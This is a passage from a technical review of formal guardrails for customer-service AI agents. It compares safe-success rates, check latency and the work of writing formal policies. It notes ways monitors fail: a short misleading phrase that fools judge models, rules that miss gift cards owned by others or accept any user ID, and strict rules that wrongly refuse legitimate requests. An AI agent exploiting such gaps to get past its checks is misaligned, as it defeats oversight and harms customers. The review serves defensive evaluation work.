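One experiment was run five times, with GPT-5.4 mini on airline tasks and a limit of three planning retries. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference could be due to chance. Agents using Soteria followed the rules in every task across the five runs, while those using AgentSpec followed them in 91.2% of tasks.

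It is also unclear how much the verified plans contribute, because He and colleagues did not test the monitor without a plan. With plans but no monitor, agents using GPT-5.4 mini still broke rules in 20% of airline tasks, and those using Gemini 3 Flash did so in 42%.

Neither this study nor the MENTOR study ran Agent-C, so neither tests its results.

### Safe success and the "verifier tax"

Utility in the Agent-C study is what other researchers call the *safe success rate*:

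$$\text{SSR} = \frac{\text{tasks completed correctly without breaking the policy}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on τ-bench, running every task three times. The guardrail intercepted 94% of forbidden actions, but agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings. In the guarded version, the same model acted as a planner that chose the next step, an actor that proposed a tool call or reply, and a verifier that approved or rejected the proposal. The verifier was a language-model judge and used no solver or proof. One version of it also received the policy's rules in its prompt.

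| | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, verifier with policy | Completed safely, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The safe success rate was just as low without a verifier, so the verifier can't have caused it. Completion also wasn't much lower when there were rejections alone. With a verifier, agents completed 21.3% of tasks with neither a rejection nor a tool error, 18.7% of those with rejections but no tool errors, and 7.7% of those with both. Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" mainly for the extra model calls and text that checking requires, but Dantas and colleagues use it for the gap between blocked actions and safe completion.

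The 94% figure comes only from GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, and it is hard to reconcile with the audit of the finished conversations. In 93.7% of that model's retail conversations, the audit found identifiers, such as customer or order numbers, that the agent shouldn't have used. Sah and colleagues attribute most unsafe successes to agents that bypassed a required step by supplying information nobody had given them. But their definition covers any identifier "not grounded in retrieved environment state". If the audit script applied this literally, an order number the customer had typed into the chat would count too.

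Their completion rates are also unstable. GPT-OSS-20B completed about 21% of retail tasks in the main experiment, which limited conversations to 15 turns. In a separate test with the same limit, it completed only 3.2%, and raising the limit to 80 turns increased this only to 5.2%. Sah and colleagues warn against comparing the two experiments because the simulated customer behaves randomly, but the difference between 21% and 3.2% is large for chance alone to explain.

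### Why enforcement helped in some studies

Model size doesn't explain why Agent-C did so much better. The smallest agent tested with it had 8 billion parameters, fewer than either of Sah and colleagues' models, and Agent-C raised that agent's safe success in retail from 11.3% to 42.1%.

Differences between the guardrails probably explain part of it. Agent-C reads the order's owner and payment method from the database, whereas a small model acting as verifier has to work from the conversation and may reject a good call or approve a bad one. After rejecting a call, Agent-C also makes the model less likely to choose it again. Sah and colleagues' verifier returns written criticism, which a small model may be unable to use.

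The simulated customers also differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer in the Agent-C tests, while Sah and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters. A customer who forgets their own order or answers the wrong question can make a task impossible for any agent. The audit rule about identifiers could also fail runs that Agent-C's rules would accept.

Task success on τ²-Bench was 70.9% with LeanGuard and 72.7% without it. The difference was small partly because the unguarded agents rarely made a call that LeanGuard's rules forbid. Sankar and colleagues also used a language model to judge the conversations, and the share it flagged fell only from 9.7% to 6.5% with LeanGuard. This measure is imperfect, but it doesn't depend on the rules that LeanGuard enforces.

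These studies suggest that a guardrail raises safe success when the agent often breaks the rules but can do the task properly once the guardrail stops it. If the agent rarely breaks the rules, there is little to gain, and every unnecessary block makes a task fail. If the agent can't do the task properly at all, blocking only changes how it fails. An organization can find out which case applies by first measuring safe success without a guardrail, using rules written by someone other than the guardrail's developer.

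### Which policies a guardrail can enforce

Benchmarks can't show whether a better guardrail would have prevented the remaining violations. In July 2026, Ray published a theory of which policies a guardrail can enforce at all. Its main example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three policies:

1. Never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list.
2. Never transfer more than a fixed total to one recipient in a day.
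3. After the user revokes access, send nothing further.

A perfect guardrail would block every violation and never interfere with an agent that is obeying the policy. Ray proves that such a guardrail is possible if and only if every violation happens at a definite action, after which nothing can repair it, and the guardrail can store enough about the history to recognise that action.

If both conditions hold, the guardrail tracks the history and refuses any action that would complete a violation. Neither Agent-C nor ContrAgent could guarantee a receipt after every refund because that rule fails the first condition. A missing receipt may still come later, so blocking the refund would interfere with agents that were going to send one. A guardrail that must decide on each action immediately can't enforce such a rule, but a system that could hold a payment until a required follow-up arrived could.

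The policy on revoked access meets both conditions, and the guardrail only has to store whether the user has revoked access. To enforce the transfer limit, the guardrail needs a running total for each recipient and day, and a clock that the agent can't change.

What a rule language can store also affects whether developers can check policies in advance. Ray considers whether a policy can ever block anything. A program can always answer this for a restricted language whose totals only rise and are compared only with fixed limits, but no program can answer it for every policy if the language has two counters that can also go down and be tested for zero.

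### When a rule depends on a fallible predicate

Of the three policies, only the one on personal data relies on a judge that can make mistakes. Ray's theorem doesn't cover this policy, because the theorem assumes that every predicate gives the right answer. A machine-checked proof about the program that evaluates the rule has the same limit. If the judge wrongly answers "no personal data", the program will allow an email that the policy forbids, even though it evaluates the rule correctly.

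If the judge independently misses 5% of forbidden emails and the agent tries to send ten of them, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. A stricter judge would miss fewer but block more harmless emails. Ray shows that each miss rate has a lowest possible rate of false blocks, which extra logic cannot reduce without giving the guardrail more information. A threshold can keep the expected risk below a target if the forbidden actions used to calibrate it resemble those the agent will propose later, but it may have to block everything to do so.

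This happened in Ray's experiments, in which 23 judges scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo. With a target of 5%, every judge's calibrated threshold blocked everything. With a target of 10%, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. The test used short instructions without their context, so judges might do better on full tool calls. An attacker can also undo the calibration by adding one short misleading phrase, which raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

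A developer can avoid the fallible predicate by writing a stricter rule. A guardrail can enforce a ban on all emails to people outside the approved list exactly and without a judge, but the ban also blocks harmless emails. The shop could likewise have customers confirm a refund by pressing a button, so that no model has to interpret their replies.

Ray also reran live agents with two judges as guardrails, with 949 runs per setting. The stricter judge reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The more lenient judge blocked 12% of calls and left task success almost unchanged at 24.3%. Successful attacks fell to 3.2% with this judge, but that drop could be due to chance.

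In 389 paired runs, 29 attacks succeeded only without the lenient judge and 22 succeeded only with it. Some of these could be ordinary variation between runs, but a block can also lead an agent to do something it otherwise wouldn't have. Ray proves that recordings of unguarded agents don't contain enough information to predict this. The replayed results for LlamaFirewall, MonPoly and ContrAgent have this weakness.

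### How a systematic review graded the evidence

Dantas and colleagues graded nine main claims in this field with GRADE, a system medical researchers use to rate how much they can trust a body of evidence. A claim starts at "High" and drops one level for each of four problems: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. The lowest rating, "Very Low", means the true figure is probably very different from the reported one.

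Seven of the nine claims received that rating, including these four:

- Run-time enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains (Agent-C and AgentSpec).
- AgentProof finds structural defects in under a second.
- ProbGuard gives up to 15.84 seconds' warning without false alarms.
- Enforcement reduces the safe success rate (the verifier tax).

Only two claims reached a "Moderate" rating. The first, that no agent scores above 60% on broad safety benchmarks, is based on a test of 16 agents with 2,000 cases. The second is about the syntax of machine-translated rules.

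The ratings depend on some debatable choices. The reviewers lowered the verifier-tax claim by one level partly because the study reported no confidence interval for its main figures, although Sah and colleagues do give standard errors for safe success. More fundamentally, the study's results don't show that enforcement reduces safe success. For the claim about 100% conformance, the reviewers recorded no conflicting results, yet AgentSpec averaged 82.27% in the Agent-C study. The reviewers also started every claim at "High", whereas GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low". Starting at "Low" would lower the two "Moderate" ratings but couldn't lower the other seven.

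The review itself has limits. One person selected the studies, although three of the reviewers later repeated the screening and mostly agreed. The reviewers did not register their plan in advance or keep full records of the search, and they could not check whether researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished. Of the 38 studies, 15 were preprints. The main search ended on 29 May 2026, so the grades don't cover LeanGuard, MENTOR, ContrAgent or Soteria.

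## How long the checks take

A guardrail that checks a call before it runs makes both the agent and the customer wait. The length of the wait depends on whether the guardrail evaluates a fixed rule, solves a formula, searches a model or calls another language model.

Checking a fixed rule takes a predictable amount of work. To check a refund, the program compares two payment methods and searches a short list of gift cards, which takes about the same work even when the request is unusual. Fetching the facts can take longer than the check itself. If the order database takes 5 milliseconds (ms) to answer and the rule takes 0.1 ms, a faster rule engine can save at most 0.1 ms.

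Searching a model can take far longer, but developers do it before deployment. AgentProof searches a workflow and MENTOR builds its game graph at that stage, so a slow search delays the release but doesn't make customers wait longer for a refund.

The time a language model takes depends mostly on how much text it generates. SingGuard-NSFA takes 45 to 57 ms in its fast mode, which generates no text, and several seconds in its slow mode. MENTOR's labeler also adds model calls. When Anand and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the labeler, they paid between 0.3 and 1.2 US cents per task.

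The time needed to solve a formula is the hardest to predict. A solver may answer one query in milliseconds and time out on another that looks much the same.

### What makes a formula slow

A solver such as Z3 guesses which parts of a formula are true, checks whether any numbers and strings fit that guess, and uses each contradiction to avoid similar guesses. If 20 rules can each be satisfied in two ways, there are $2^{20}$ combinations, about a million. The solver usually rules out most of them after a few contradictions, but it isn't guaranteed to.

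For the refund to the PayPal account, the call and the records supplied every value, so the solver had no unknowns to find. Solving becomes difficult when values are unknown, as in an analysis before deployment or a rule about what the agent will do later.

Open strings are one source of trouble. Agent-C's rules can join strings, measure their length and test whether one contains another. These tests are quick on known text. But suppose the solver has to find $x$ and $y$ such that

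$$x \cdot \text{"-"} \cdot y = \text{"a-b-c"}$$

where the dot joins strings. The first hyphen could be the separator, or the second, so the solver has two cases to try. If unknown strings appear on both sides of the equation, it also has to consider how the pieces line up, and each choice can create new pieces to match.

A formula is harder to check when it multiplies two unknowns. While an agent is refunding three identical items, the total is 3 × price, which is linear and easy to handle. Before deployment, the quantity is also unknown, so the total is quantity × price. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can decide, for every equation of this general kind, whether it has a whole-number solution. Agent-C's language allows such products, though the retail rules in the paper don't use them.

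Quantifiers, the "for every" and "there exists" of logic, cause a different problem, because the number of comparisons they require can grow much faster than the trace. Agent-C's authentication rule requires that for every step that reads an order, there exists an earlier step that found its owner. On a finished trace, a program can replace the quantifiers with a list of comparisons between steps. A trace of 30 steps has 435 pairs of steps, and a trace of 300 steps has 44,850. For a rule that relates three steps, the 300-step trace would have about 4.5 million combinations.

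Agent-C's traces aren't finished. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* requires only that a trace end at some point, without fixing when, so the solver can't list all the steps. It has to choose which steps to try in the rule, and it may keep trying new ones until it stops and returns "unknown".

### Published times

The available figures measure such different things that nobody should read the table as a ranking.

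| System | What the figure covers | Time | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | One access request, evaluated by the Lean model | About 5 microseconds | Amazon |
| Microsoft's toolkit | One policy decision | Under 0.1 ms for 99% of decisions | Microsoft |
| AgentSpec | Overhead of the rules | Milliseconds | Its developers |
| LeanGuard | Search for a permitted version of a denied call | Median 2 ms, at most 70 ms | Its developers |
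| LeanGuard | Checking the proof for the version found | Median 8 ms | Its developers |
| SingGuard-NSFA | One message in fast mode | 45 to 57 ms | Ant Group |
| AgentSpec | Extra time per whole task | 76 seconds on average | Agent-C's developers |
| Agent-C | Extra time per whole task | 147 seconds on average | Its developers |
| DynaGuard | Extra time per whole task | 161 seconds on average | Agent-C's developers |

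The LeanGuard figures measure the offline search by Sankar and colleagues, not an ordinary decision to allow or deny a call. That decision involves no proof search, so it is probably quick, but the 2 ms figure doesn't show how long it takes.

Anand and colleagues describe the delay from both forms of MENTOR, and from two of the three rival guardrails they tested, as negligible compared with running no guardrail. They used machines with two Nvidia A100 GPUs and two Intel Xeon Gold processors.

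AgentSpec's two figures in the table differ by a factor of thousands. Even if every check took 10 ms, it would take more than 7,000 checks to add 76 seconds to a task. The extra time must come from something other than the checks, most likely from the agent writing another call or carrying on a longer conversation after a block.

The same doubt applies to Agent-C. Its developers timed the Qwen3-32B agent on a server with four Nvidia H100 GPUs and a 72-core Intel processor:

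| | Ordinary tasks | Adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 333 s | 28 s |
| AgentSpec | 409 s | 25 s |
| Agent-C | 480 s | 50 s |
| DynaGuard | 494 s | 44 s |

Agent-C made ordinary tasks 44% longer. Its developers call this overhead significantly lower than DynaGuard's, but the difference is only 14 seconds, and Agent-C was slower than DynaGuard on adversarial tasks. DynaGuard does need more GPU memory, since its second model raised peak use from 67.7 to 81.4 gigabytes, compared with 69.7 for Agent-C. Adversarial tasks finished sooner with AgentSpec than with no guardrail, presumably because a blocked conversation can end early.

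None of these times measures the solver alone. Agents with Agent-C also completed more tasks properly, which may take more steps than failing. The average of 147 extra seconds could equally reflect about one of Agent-C's two-minute solver timeouts per task, or a solver that always answered instantly and an agent that spent the time rewriting calls.

When Agent-C had to start over, it discarded text that took Qwen3-8B about 5 seconds per step to write on retail tasks and 10 seconds (498 tokens) on airline tasks, assuming 50 tokens a second. The model also had to reread an average of 1,439 tokens of input on retail tasks and 2,518 on airline tasks. When Agent-C could go back within a call, it wasted less than half a second per step. Qwen3-8B breaks the rules unusually often, so a stronger agent would lose less time this way.

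### Solvers at Amazon's scale

Amazon has for years used SMT solvers to check access policies, the rules that determine who may read or change a customer's data in the cloud. In *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (2022), Neha Rungta describes how use of Zelkova, the company's policy checker, grew within five years from a thousand solver calls a day to a billion, or more than 11,000 a second. Zelkova sends the same query to several solvers and takes the first answer. This reduces the risk that one of them gets stuck, but means running them all.

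This shows that solving can be routine in a large commercial service. It is weaker evidence about agents, because Zelkova's queries concern a policy rather than a trace that grows with each call. A developer also can't tell from the number of queries how long the slowest ones take.

### A budget for 30 calls

Suppose the retail agent makes 30 tool calls, the model takes two seconds to produce each one, and the tools respond instantly. Without a guardrail, the task takes 60 seconds.

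| Time per check | Added to the task | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms (fixed rules) | 0.003 s | 60.003 s |
| 50 ms (classifier) | 1.5 s | 61.5 s |
| 2 s (a model that writes a verdict) | 60 s | 120 s |

No customer would notice the first delay, and few would notice the second. The third doubles the length of the conversation. If the guardrail also scans every tool result, the added times double, and the task takes three minutes with the slowest check.

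Thirty calls is a long task for a customer-service agent. In the τ²-Bench runs with hints, LeanGuard checked 11,462 calls in 1,390 conversations, or about eight per conversation. A shorter task reduces the total wait but not the percentage that checks add, which depends only on how long a check takes compared with a model step. If a faster model needed 0.2 seconds per step, a 50 ms check would add 25%.

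A shop can reduce the delay from a slow judge by using it only on calls where a mistake would be hard to undo. If 3 of the 30 calls change a record, judging only those adds 6 seconds instead of 60. The other 27 calls still need a check, since reading another customer's order also breaks the policy, but a fixed rule can do that check.

### What a rare timeout does

Averages conceal the slowest runs. Suppose the checks are normally instant, but a few of them run for 10 seconds and then time out. If timeouts are independent and the agent carries on after each one, the same 30-call task looks like this:

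| Checks that time out | Average added per task | Tasks with at least one timeout | Time within which 99% of tasks finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 s | 0.3% | 60 s |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 s | 3.0% | 70 s |
| 1 in 100 | 3 s | 26% | 80 s |

If one check in 1,000 times out, the average task takes only half a percent longer, so a benchmark that reported averages would show almost no delay from the guardrail. But about one customer in 33 waits an extra 10 seconds or more. With Agent-C's two-minute limit, those customers' tasks would take three minutes instead of one.

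Microsoft's figure covers the fastest 99% of decisions, but a task with 30 decisions has a 26% chance of including at least one from the slowest 1%. Developers using a solver most need to know about these slow decisions, although even the slowest are probably quick for a program that only evaluates fixed rules.

Timeouts are also unlikely to be independent. If something in the customer's order makes one formula hard to solve, the next query about that order will probably be hard too. After a timeout, Agent-C prompts the model for another call, which leads to another query. Three attempts could take six minutes before the agent receives an error message.

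A guardrail that fails closed also turns each timeout into a refusal. If one check in 1,000 times out, about 3% of honest customers have a legitimate call blocked, no matter how accurate the rules are. Allowing the call would be worse, because an attacker who found a way to make queries slow could then get anything approved. A shorter time limit reduces the wait but causes some calls to be refused that the solver would have approved a moment later. When a refund check times out, it may be sensible to pass the case to a person.

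### Ways to make checks faster

Developers can run the solver before deployment, as they do with Cedar, and apply only fixed rules during the conversation. But they have to repeat the analysis whenever the policy changes, and it covers only the properties they thought to check.

When Sankar and colleagues replayed LeanGuard's proofs, a file of up to 416 theorems took 43 to 50 seconds to compile, almost all of it spent loading Lean and its mathematical library. That delay is acceptable when a developer is building a policy, but the Lean-Agent Protocol would require a new proof for every trade, so it would have to keep Lean loaded between trades. LeanGuard's search suggests that simple proofs take only milliseconds once Lean is loaded, but a trading limit that is harder to prove could take much longer.

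Compiling rules about the order of actions into an automaton or a game graph makes each check a single move between states, however long the conversation has been. But a finite graph can't store arbitrary names or numbers. MENTOR therefore tracks each pair of cities separately, so that a distance check for Toronto and Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal. A shop's guardrail would have to track each customer order separately. State explosion can also make the graph too large to build.

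MENTOR also avoids most solving on permitted calls, because its prompt shield uses Z3 only after blocking a call. The token shield does more work in advance because it must identify unsafe values before the model starts writing.

A guardrail that has to solve a formula at every call can reuse earlier work, as Agent-C does. Over 30 calls, a solver that starts over each time would process 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 recorded steps, while one that only adds the newest step would process 30. But the solver has to keep its state in memory for every open conversation, and a new step can still make the formula hard to solve.

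Caching avoids repeating a check, but a stored verdict can go out of date, as happened with the expired permissions in Raucle's checker. LeanGuard's snapshots carry a *revision*, a short code computed from the records the decision depends on. A cache could use this kind of code to discard a verdict when the records change. It would still have to read the database to compute the code, so it would save only the time spent evaluating the rules.

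The most reliable way to avoid slow formulas is to prevent developers from writing them. MENTOR's constraints have no quantifiers, and their arithmetic covers only whole numbers and excludes products of two unknowns. A developer can therefore limit the refund for three items but can't write a general rule about quantity × price when both are unknown. Someone would have to add the total as a separate value and make sure the shop's code computes it correctly. Even with these restrictions, checks can still be slow when the value of a string is left open.

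### When the delay matters

The papers on AgentSpec and Agent-C both include timing results. Dantas and colleagues cover both systems in their review, but they count five of six enforcement systems as having published no measured overhead. The more serious gap is in what researchers measure. Agent-C's averages cover whole tasks, so a developer can't tell how long the solver takes. LeanGuard's search times don't show how long an ordinary decision takes. No published result for either system shows how often a run-time check times out.

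Speed is a weak reason to reject formal methods for the retail agent. Its three rules compare a call with known facts, so the shop can analyse them with a solver before deployment and then enforce them as ordinary code. The model takes seconds to write each call, so these checks would add little to the wait. Blocked calls will probably cause longer delays than the checks, so telling the agent clearly what to do next may save more time than a faster engine.

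The delay is an obstacle when a second model has to write a verdict before every call, especially in a spoken conversation, where a two-second pause is awkward. It can also be a problem for agents that make hundreds of quick calls, and for small models running on a phone, where a second model would compete for the same processor and memory. Running a solver at every call is hard to justify in a service that promises a response within a fixed time, unless the rules exclude the kinds of formula that can keep the solver running indefinitely. Even where customers can wait, slow queries take up capacity. On a 72-core server like the one used for Agent-C, 72 queries that each ran for two minutes on one core would leave no core free for other customers' requests during that time.

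## The work of writing a formal policy

Once a rule engine has the facts about a refund, it can check them against the shop's rules in a fraction of a millisecond. Writing those rules takes much longer, because someone first has to decide exactly what the policy means.

### From a policy document to working rules

Most of the work is the same for any guardrail that uses written rules:

| Step | Any rule-based guardrail | Extra work for a formal one |
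|---|---|---|
| Find the rules | Read the policy and ask the people who apply it | None |
| Choose predicates | Decide which yes-or-no tests the rules need | Define each test for every case, including missing data |
| Connect the data | Write code that reads each fact from a source the agent can't alter | State what the proof assumes about that code |
| Write the rules | Use the engine's language | Stay within what the solver or proof assistant can handle |
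| Test | Run the rules on examples | Choose properties to prove and interpret counterexamples |
| Revise | Update the rules when tools change | Repeat the analysis and recheck its assumptions |

The retail policy from τ-bench, which *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reprints, has about 30 short points. Some only describe the shop, such as that it sells 50 types of product. Others, such as a ban on subjective recommendations, concern what the agent writes, so a check on tool calls can't enforce them.

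Two careful readers could also formalise the same point differently. The policy states that "exchange or modify order tools can only be called once", which could mean once per order or once per conversation. A later passage applies the limit only to changing the items in an order. If a customer corrects the delivery address and then wants a different shirt size, the second change is allowed only under this narrower reading. Only someone at the shop can settle which reading is right, and that person may also know unwritten exceptions, such as what staff do when the original card has expired.

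The developer next chooses predicates. "This order has arrived" is easy to define because the database stores each order's status, but "the customer has confirmed" is harder because the developer must decide what a yes covers. In Agent-C's rule for cancelling an order, the recorded confirmation must include the tool's name and the order number. If a developer copied that pattern for returns, a yes to one payment method would also count for any other. Of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped on τ²-Bench, Sankar and colleagues classed 338 as changes without the customer's confirmation.

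Each predicate then needs code that reads the relevant fact. Agent-C has 11 such functions for the retail tasks, which return facts like an order's owner or status. Predicates about free text take more preparation. In MENTOR, the policy writer has to list the labels that a tool's reply can receive, such as "at least 500 km", and describe how to extract details from the user's request. Anand and colleagues assembled about 10,300 examples labeled by GPT-4.1 to train their small labeler.

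When writing the rules, the author has to spell out things that a human reader would take for granted. An agent that looks up an order and then stops has broken no prohibition, so MENTOR's policies also contain duties. For the shop, a duty to complete a requested refund could be $\mathbf{F}\,\text{refund}$. But customers change their minds, so the author also has to include that exception:

$$\mathbf{F}\,(\text{refund} \lor \text{withdrawn})$$

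Without it, MENTOR would keep reminding the agent to issue a refund that nobody wants.

The work continues after deployment. Suppose the shop's payment provider changes the prefix of its gift card IDs from "gift_card" to "gc". Agent-C's printed refund rule would then block refunds to cards with the new prefix, unless the customer had paid for the order with that card. Any proof about the rule would remain valid, but the rule would no longer cover every gift card.

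When a new tool is added, the guardrail's default applies to it until someone writes a rule, as would happen if the shop added a function that issues store credit. On DTap, 13% of the calls LeanGuard stopped during attacks used tools whose effects it couldn't model.

### How large the policies are

The published counts measure different things, but they give a sense of scale:

| Policy | Size | What it covers |
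|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard on τ²-Bench | 45 rules in 583 lines | 43 tools in three domains |
| LeanGuard on DTap | One template and 199 tool contracts | Seven domains |
| AgentSpec for a household robot | 12 rules | 250 risky cases |
| Email workflow for the SPIN model checker | About 60 lines | Eight nodes |

LeanGuard's τ²-Bench policies average about one rule per tool and 13 lines per rule, so one person could read them all in a day. The count doesn't include the adapter that reads the database.

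The DTap figure is a better guide for a company with many tools. Each contract specifies what arguments a tool accepts and what the call does, such as reading a record or placing a trade. Sankar and colleagues used a reviewed contract for each of the 199 tools. If each review took 15 minutes, reviewing all of them would take about 50 hours, more than a working week.

The papers on Agent-C and MENTOR don't give the number of rules, and figures for person-hours are even harder to find. Anand and colleagues report only that they translated the manuals using a Claude subscription that cost $100 a month. That price doesn't include the time anyone spends reading the result.

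### The gift card that belongs to someone else

Agent-C's refund rule shows how a condition can disappear during formalisation. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes the policy as allowing refunds to "an existing gift card in the user's account", although the benchmark's own text has only "an existing gift card". The printed rule checks only whether the payment ID contains "gift_card", not whether the card exists or is in the user's account.

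Agent-C already had a function that could have helped. It returns "true" only if the order's owner has the payment method on their account and can use it. But the developers reserve it in their notes for two other tools, one that exchanges delivered items and one that changes the items in a pending order.

The complete specification, which is in the project's code repository, could still check the account in a separate clause, so the printed rule alone doesn't prove that the tested system had the gap. The experiments don't show whether it did, because no customer in the 17 adversarial retail tasks asks for a refund to a gift card that isn't on their account. In two of the tasks, the customer asks to use such a card, but to pay for a pending order.

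Whether a proof would catch the mistake depends on what the developer tries to prove. Let $s$ mean that the payment method matches the order's, $g$ that its ID contains "gift_card", and $a$ that it is on the customer's account. The printed rule is

$$s \lor g$$

Suppose the developer asks whether this rule ever allows a refund to anything other than the order's payment method or a gift card. If they define "gift card" by the same text match, the query is

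$$(s \lor g) \land \neg(s \lor g)$$

The solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the proof succeeds, but only because the property repeats the rule. A more useful query looks for a refund to a new payment method that isn't on the account:

$$(s \lor g) \land \neg s \land \neg a$$

This query is satisfiable, for example by a gift card that belongs to another customer. If the developer changes the rule to $s \lor (g \land a)$, the same query becomes unsatisfiable.

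The solver can find the gap only because the developer thought of the account and introduced the predicate $a$. The printed rule has no such predicate, so no query built from its terms alone could mention the account.

The corrected rule still depends on the code behind each letter. Agent-C's function reads the account of the order's owner, so the rule needs the separate check that the customer is that owner. Agent-C's soundness theorem would hold for either version of the rule.

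### Valid syntax and correct meaning

Language models can draft formal rules in seconds, and a parser can quickly check their syntax, but it can't check whether the rules match the policy's meaning.

Planetarium, an early benchmark from 2024, tests how well models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for such problems. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% had valid syntax but only 24.8% had the right meaning, so about 71% would have loaded without an error message but described the wrong problem. Dantas and colleagues give a range of 24.8% to 34.2% for correct meaning on one such benchmark and call specification the bottleneck in making agents safe.

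These figures come from tests of GPT-4o, an old model, on planning problems rather than refund policies, so they don't predict how well a 2026 model would translate the shop's rules. Newer tests are more relevant, but they measure how agents behave under the translated rules and don't compare those rules with a correct version.

In one of these tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the retail rules for Agent-C. With these rules, Qwen3-8B obeyed the policy in every ordinary task and had a utility of 42.11%, the same results as with the handwritten rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* concludes that language models make Agent-C much easier to adopt.

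But Claude had a lot of help from its prompt, which contained the English policy, descriptions of the tools, a worked example of a rule for cancelling orders, advice on combining conditions, and all 11 functions for reading the database. People had therefore already chosen most of the predicates and connected them to data. The prompt also limited the account check to the two other tools, so following the instructions would have left the gift-card gap in place.

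The paper prints one handwritten rule beside Claude's version. It covers the tool that reads a customer's profile. The handwritten rule requires an earlier lookup by email, or by name and zip code, and requires the profile to belong to the customer whom the lookup found. Claude's rule is longer. With simplified names, it looks like this:

```
( Before(cancel_order, True, read_profile, found)
  || Before(return_items, True, read_profile, found)
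  || ... the same for four other tools ... )
&& Before(read_profile(any_user), True, find_by_email, found)
```

Claude's additions check almost nothing, although the paper describes them as extra checks and calls both versions correct. Each *Before* in the brackets requires the agent to read the profile before using one particular tool, and it holds automatically if the agent never uses that tool. Because "or" joins the six conditions, the group fails only if the agent has used all six tools without reading the profile first, which would happen in hardly any conversation.

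The last line has a more serious weakness, since it accepts any user ID. By itself, it would let a customer authenticate with their own email address and then have the agent read somebody else's profile. The test couldn't have revealed this, because it used only ordinary customers, who don't ask for other people's data.

### Two models that check each other

MENTOR's translation process uses one language model to look for mistakes in another's work:

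1. A *translator* writes rules from the manual and the descriptions of the tools.
2. An *evaluator* reads the manual, invents example traces and labels each one as compliant or not.
3. An ordinary program runs the rules on these traces and lists every disagreement with the labels.
4. The translator either corrects the rules or contests a label by citing the manual, and the evaluator then reconsiders the label.
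5. An *orchestrator* settles any disagreements that remain.

The process ends when the rules agree with all the traces or after a fixed number of rounds.

This could catch the gift-card gap. Suppose the translator writes the text match, and the evaluator writes a trace in which a customer sends a refund to a friend's gift card. The evaluator labels the trace as a violation, but the rule allows it. The translator then has to add the account check or argue that the policy requires only "an existing gift card". If the evaluator never generates such a case, the process can end in full agreement with the gap still there. In the main experiments, Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 for the whole process, so the same misreading could affect both the rules and the labels. They describe agreement as some evidence that the rules match the manual, not as proof.

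They also had other models write the rules. The table shows how often three small agents completed a task correctly in all three attempts when guarded by each set of rules:

| Rules written by | Operations: Llama 3.1 | Operations: Qwen3 | Operations: Gemma 4 | Retail: Llama 3.1 | Retail: Qwen3 | Retail: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38% | 64% | 75% | 28% | 39% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 68% | 79% | 9% | 39% | 35% |
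| Claude Sonnet | 9% | 34% | 68% | 25% | 46% | 32% |

In company operations, the rules from Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 were much better than those from Sonnet for two of the three agents. Anand and colleagues conclude that the process needs a strong model. The retail results don't show this clearly, since most of the differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.5's retail rules did much worse than Opus 5's with Llama 3.1, so a model that translates one manual well may do badly on another.

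MENTOR's process didn't improve every kind of guardrail. Opus 5 also wrote two sets of rules for AgentSpec, one from four or five example tasks per domain and one with MENTOR's process. Across the four domains and four agents tested, agents completed an average of 32% of tasks in all five attempts with the first set and 33% with the second. They completed 32% without a guardrail and 47% with MENTOR. MENTOR's rules and the second AgentSpec set came from the same process, so most of MENTOR's lead is probably due to its richer rule language and its advice to the agent.

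Sankar and colleagues instead rely on human reviewers to correct the rules that a language model drafts for LeanGuard. The model's mistakes stay out of the running system only if the reviewers notice them. A reviewer who reads Claude's profile rule quickly could easily take the six extra conditions for added caution.

### Who pays when a rule is too strict

Developers who are unsure what a policy means may choose the stricter reading because it seems safer. Two of LeanGuard's 45 rules are stricter than the τ²-Bench policy. Sankar and colleagues report that 164 of the 1,702 calls LeanGuard stopped on the benchmark, about one in ten, broke only these two rules.

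An overly strict policy can reduce success the most when the agent is capable, so a company that pays for a better model could lose most of the benefit. On DTap, where LeanGuard's policy allowed no changes to any records, the smallest agent's success rate on harmless tasks fell from 20.2% to 10.3%, while the largest agent's fell from 74.9% to 18.1%.

When a policy causes wrong refusals, customers and support staff deal with much of the trouble, and the policy's author may never hear about it. A customer who gives up after a wrong refusal may leave no record, whereas a wrong refund shows up in the accounts.

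Suppose the agent handles 2,000 returns a week and a strict rule wrongly stops 2% of them. If staff spend 10 minutes on each of those 40 returns, they spend nearly 7 hours a week, which costs about $167 at $25 an hour, not counting lost sales from customers who shop elsewhere next time. The rule pays for itself in staff time if it prevents one wrong $200 refund a week, but not if it prevents only one a month.

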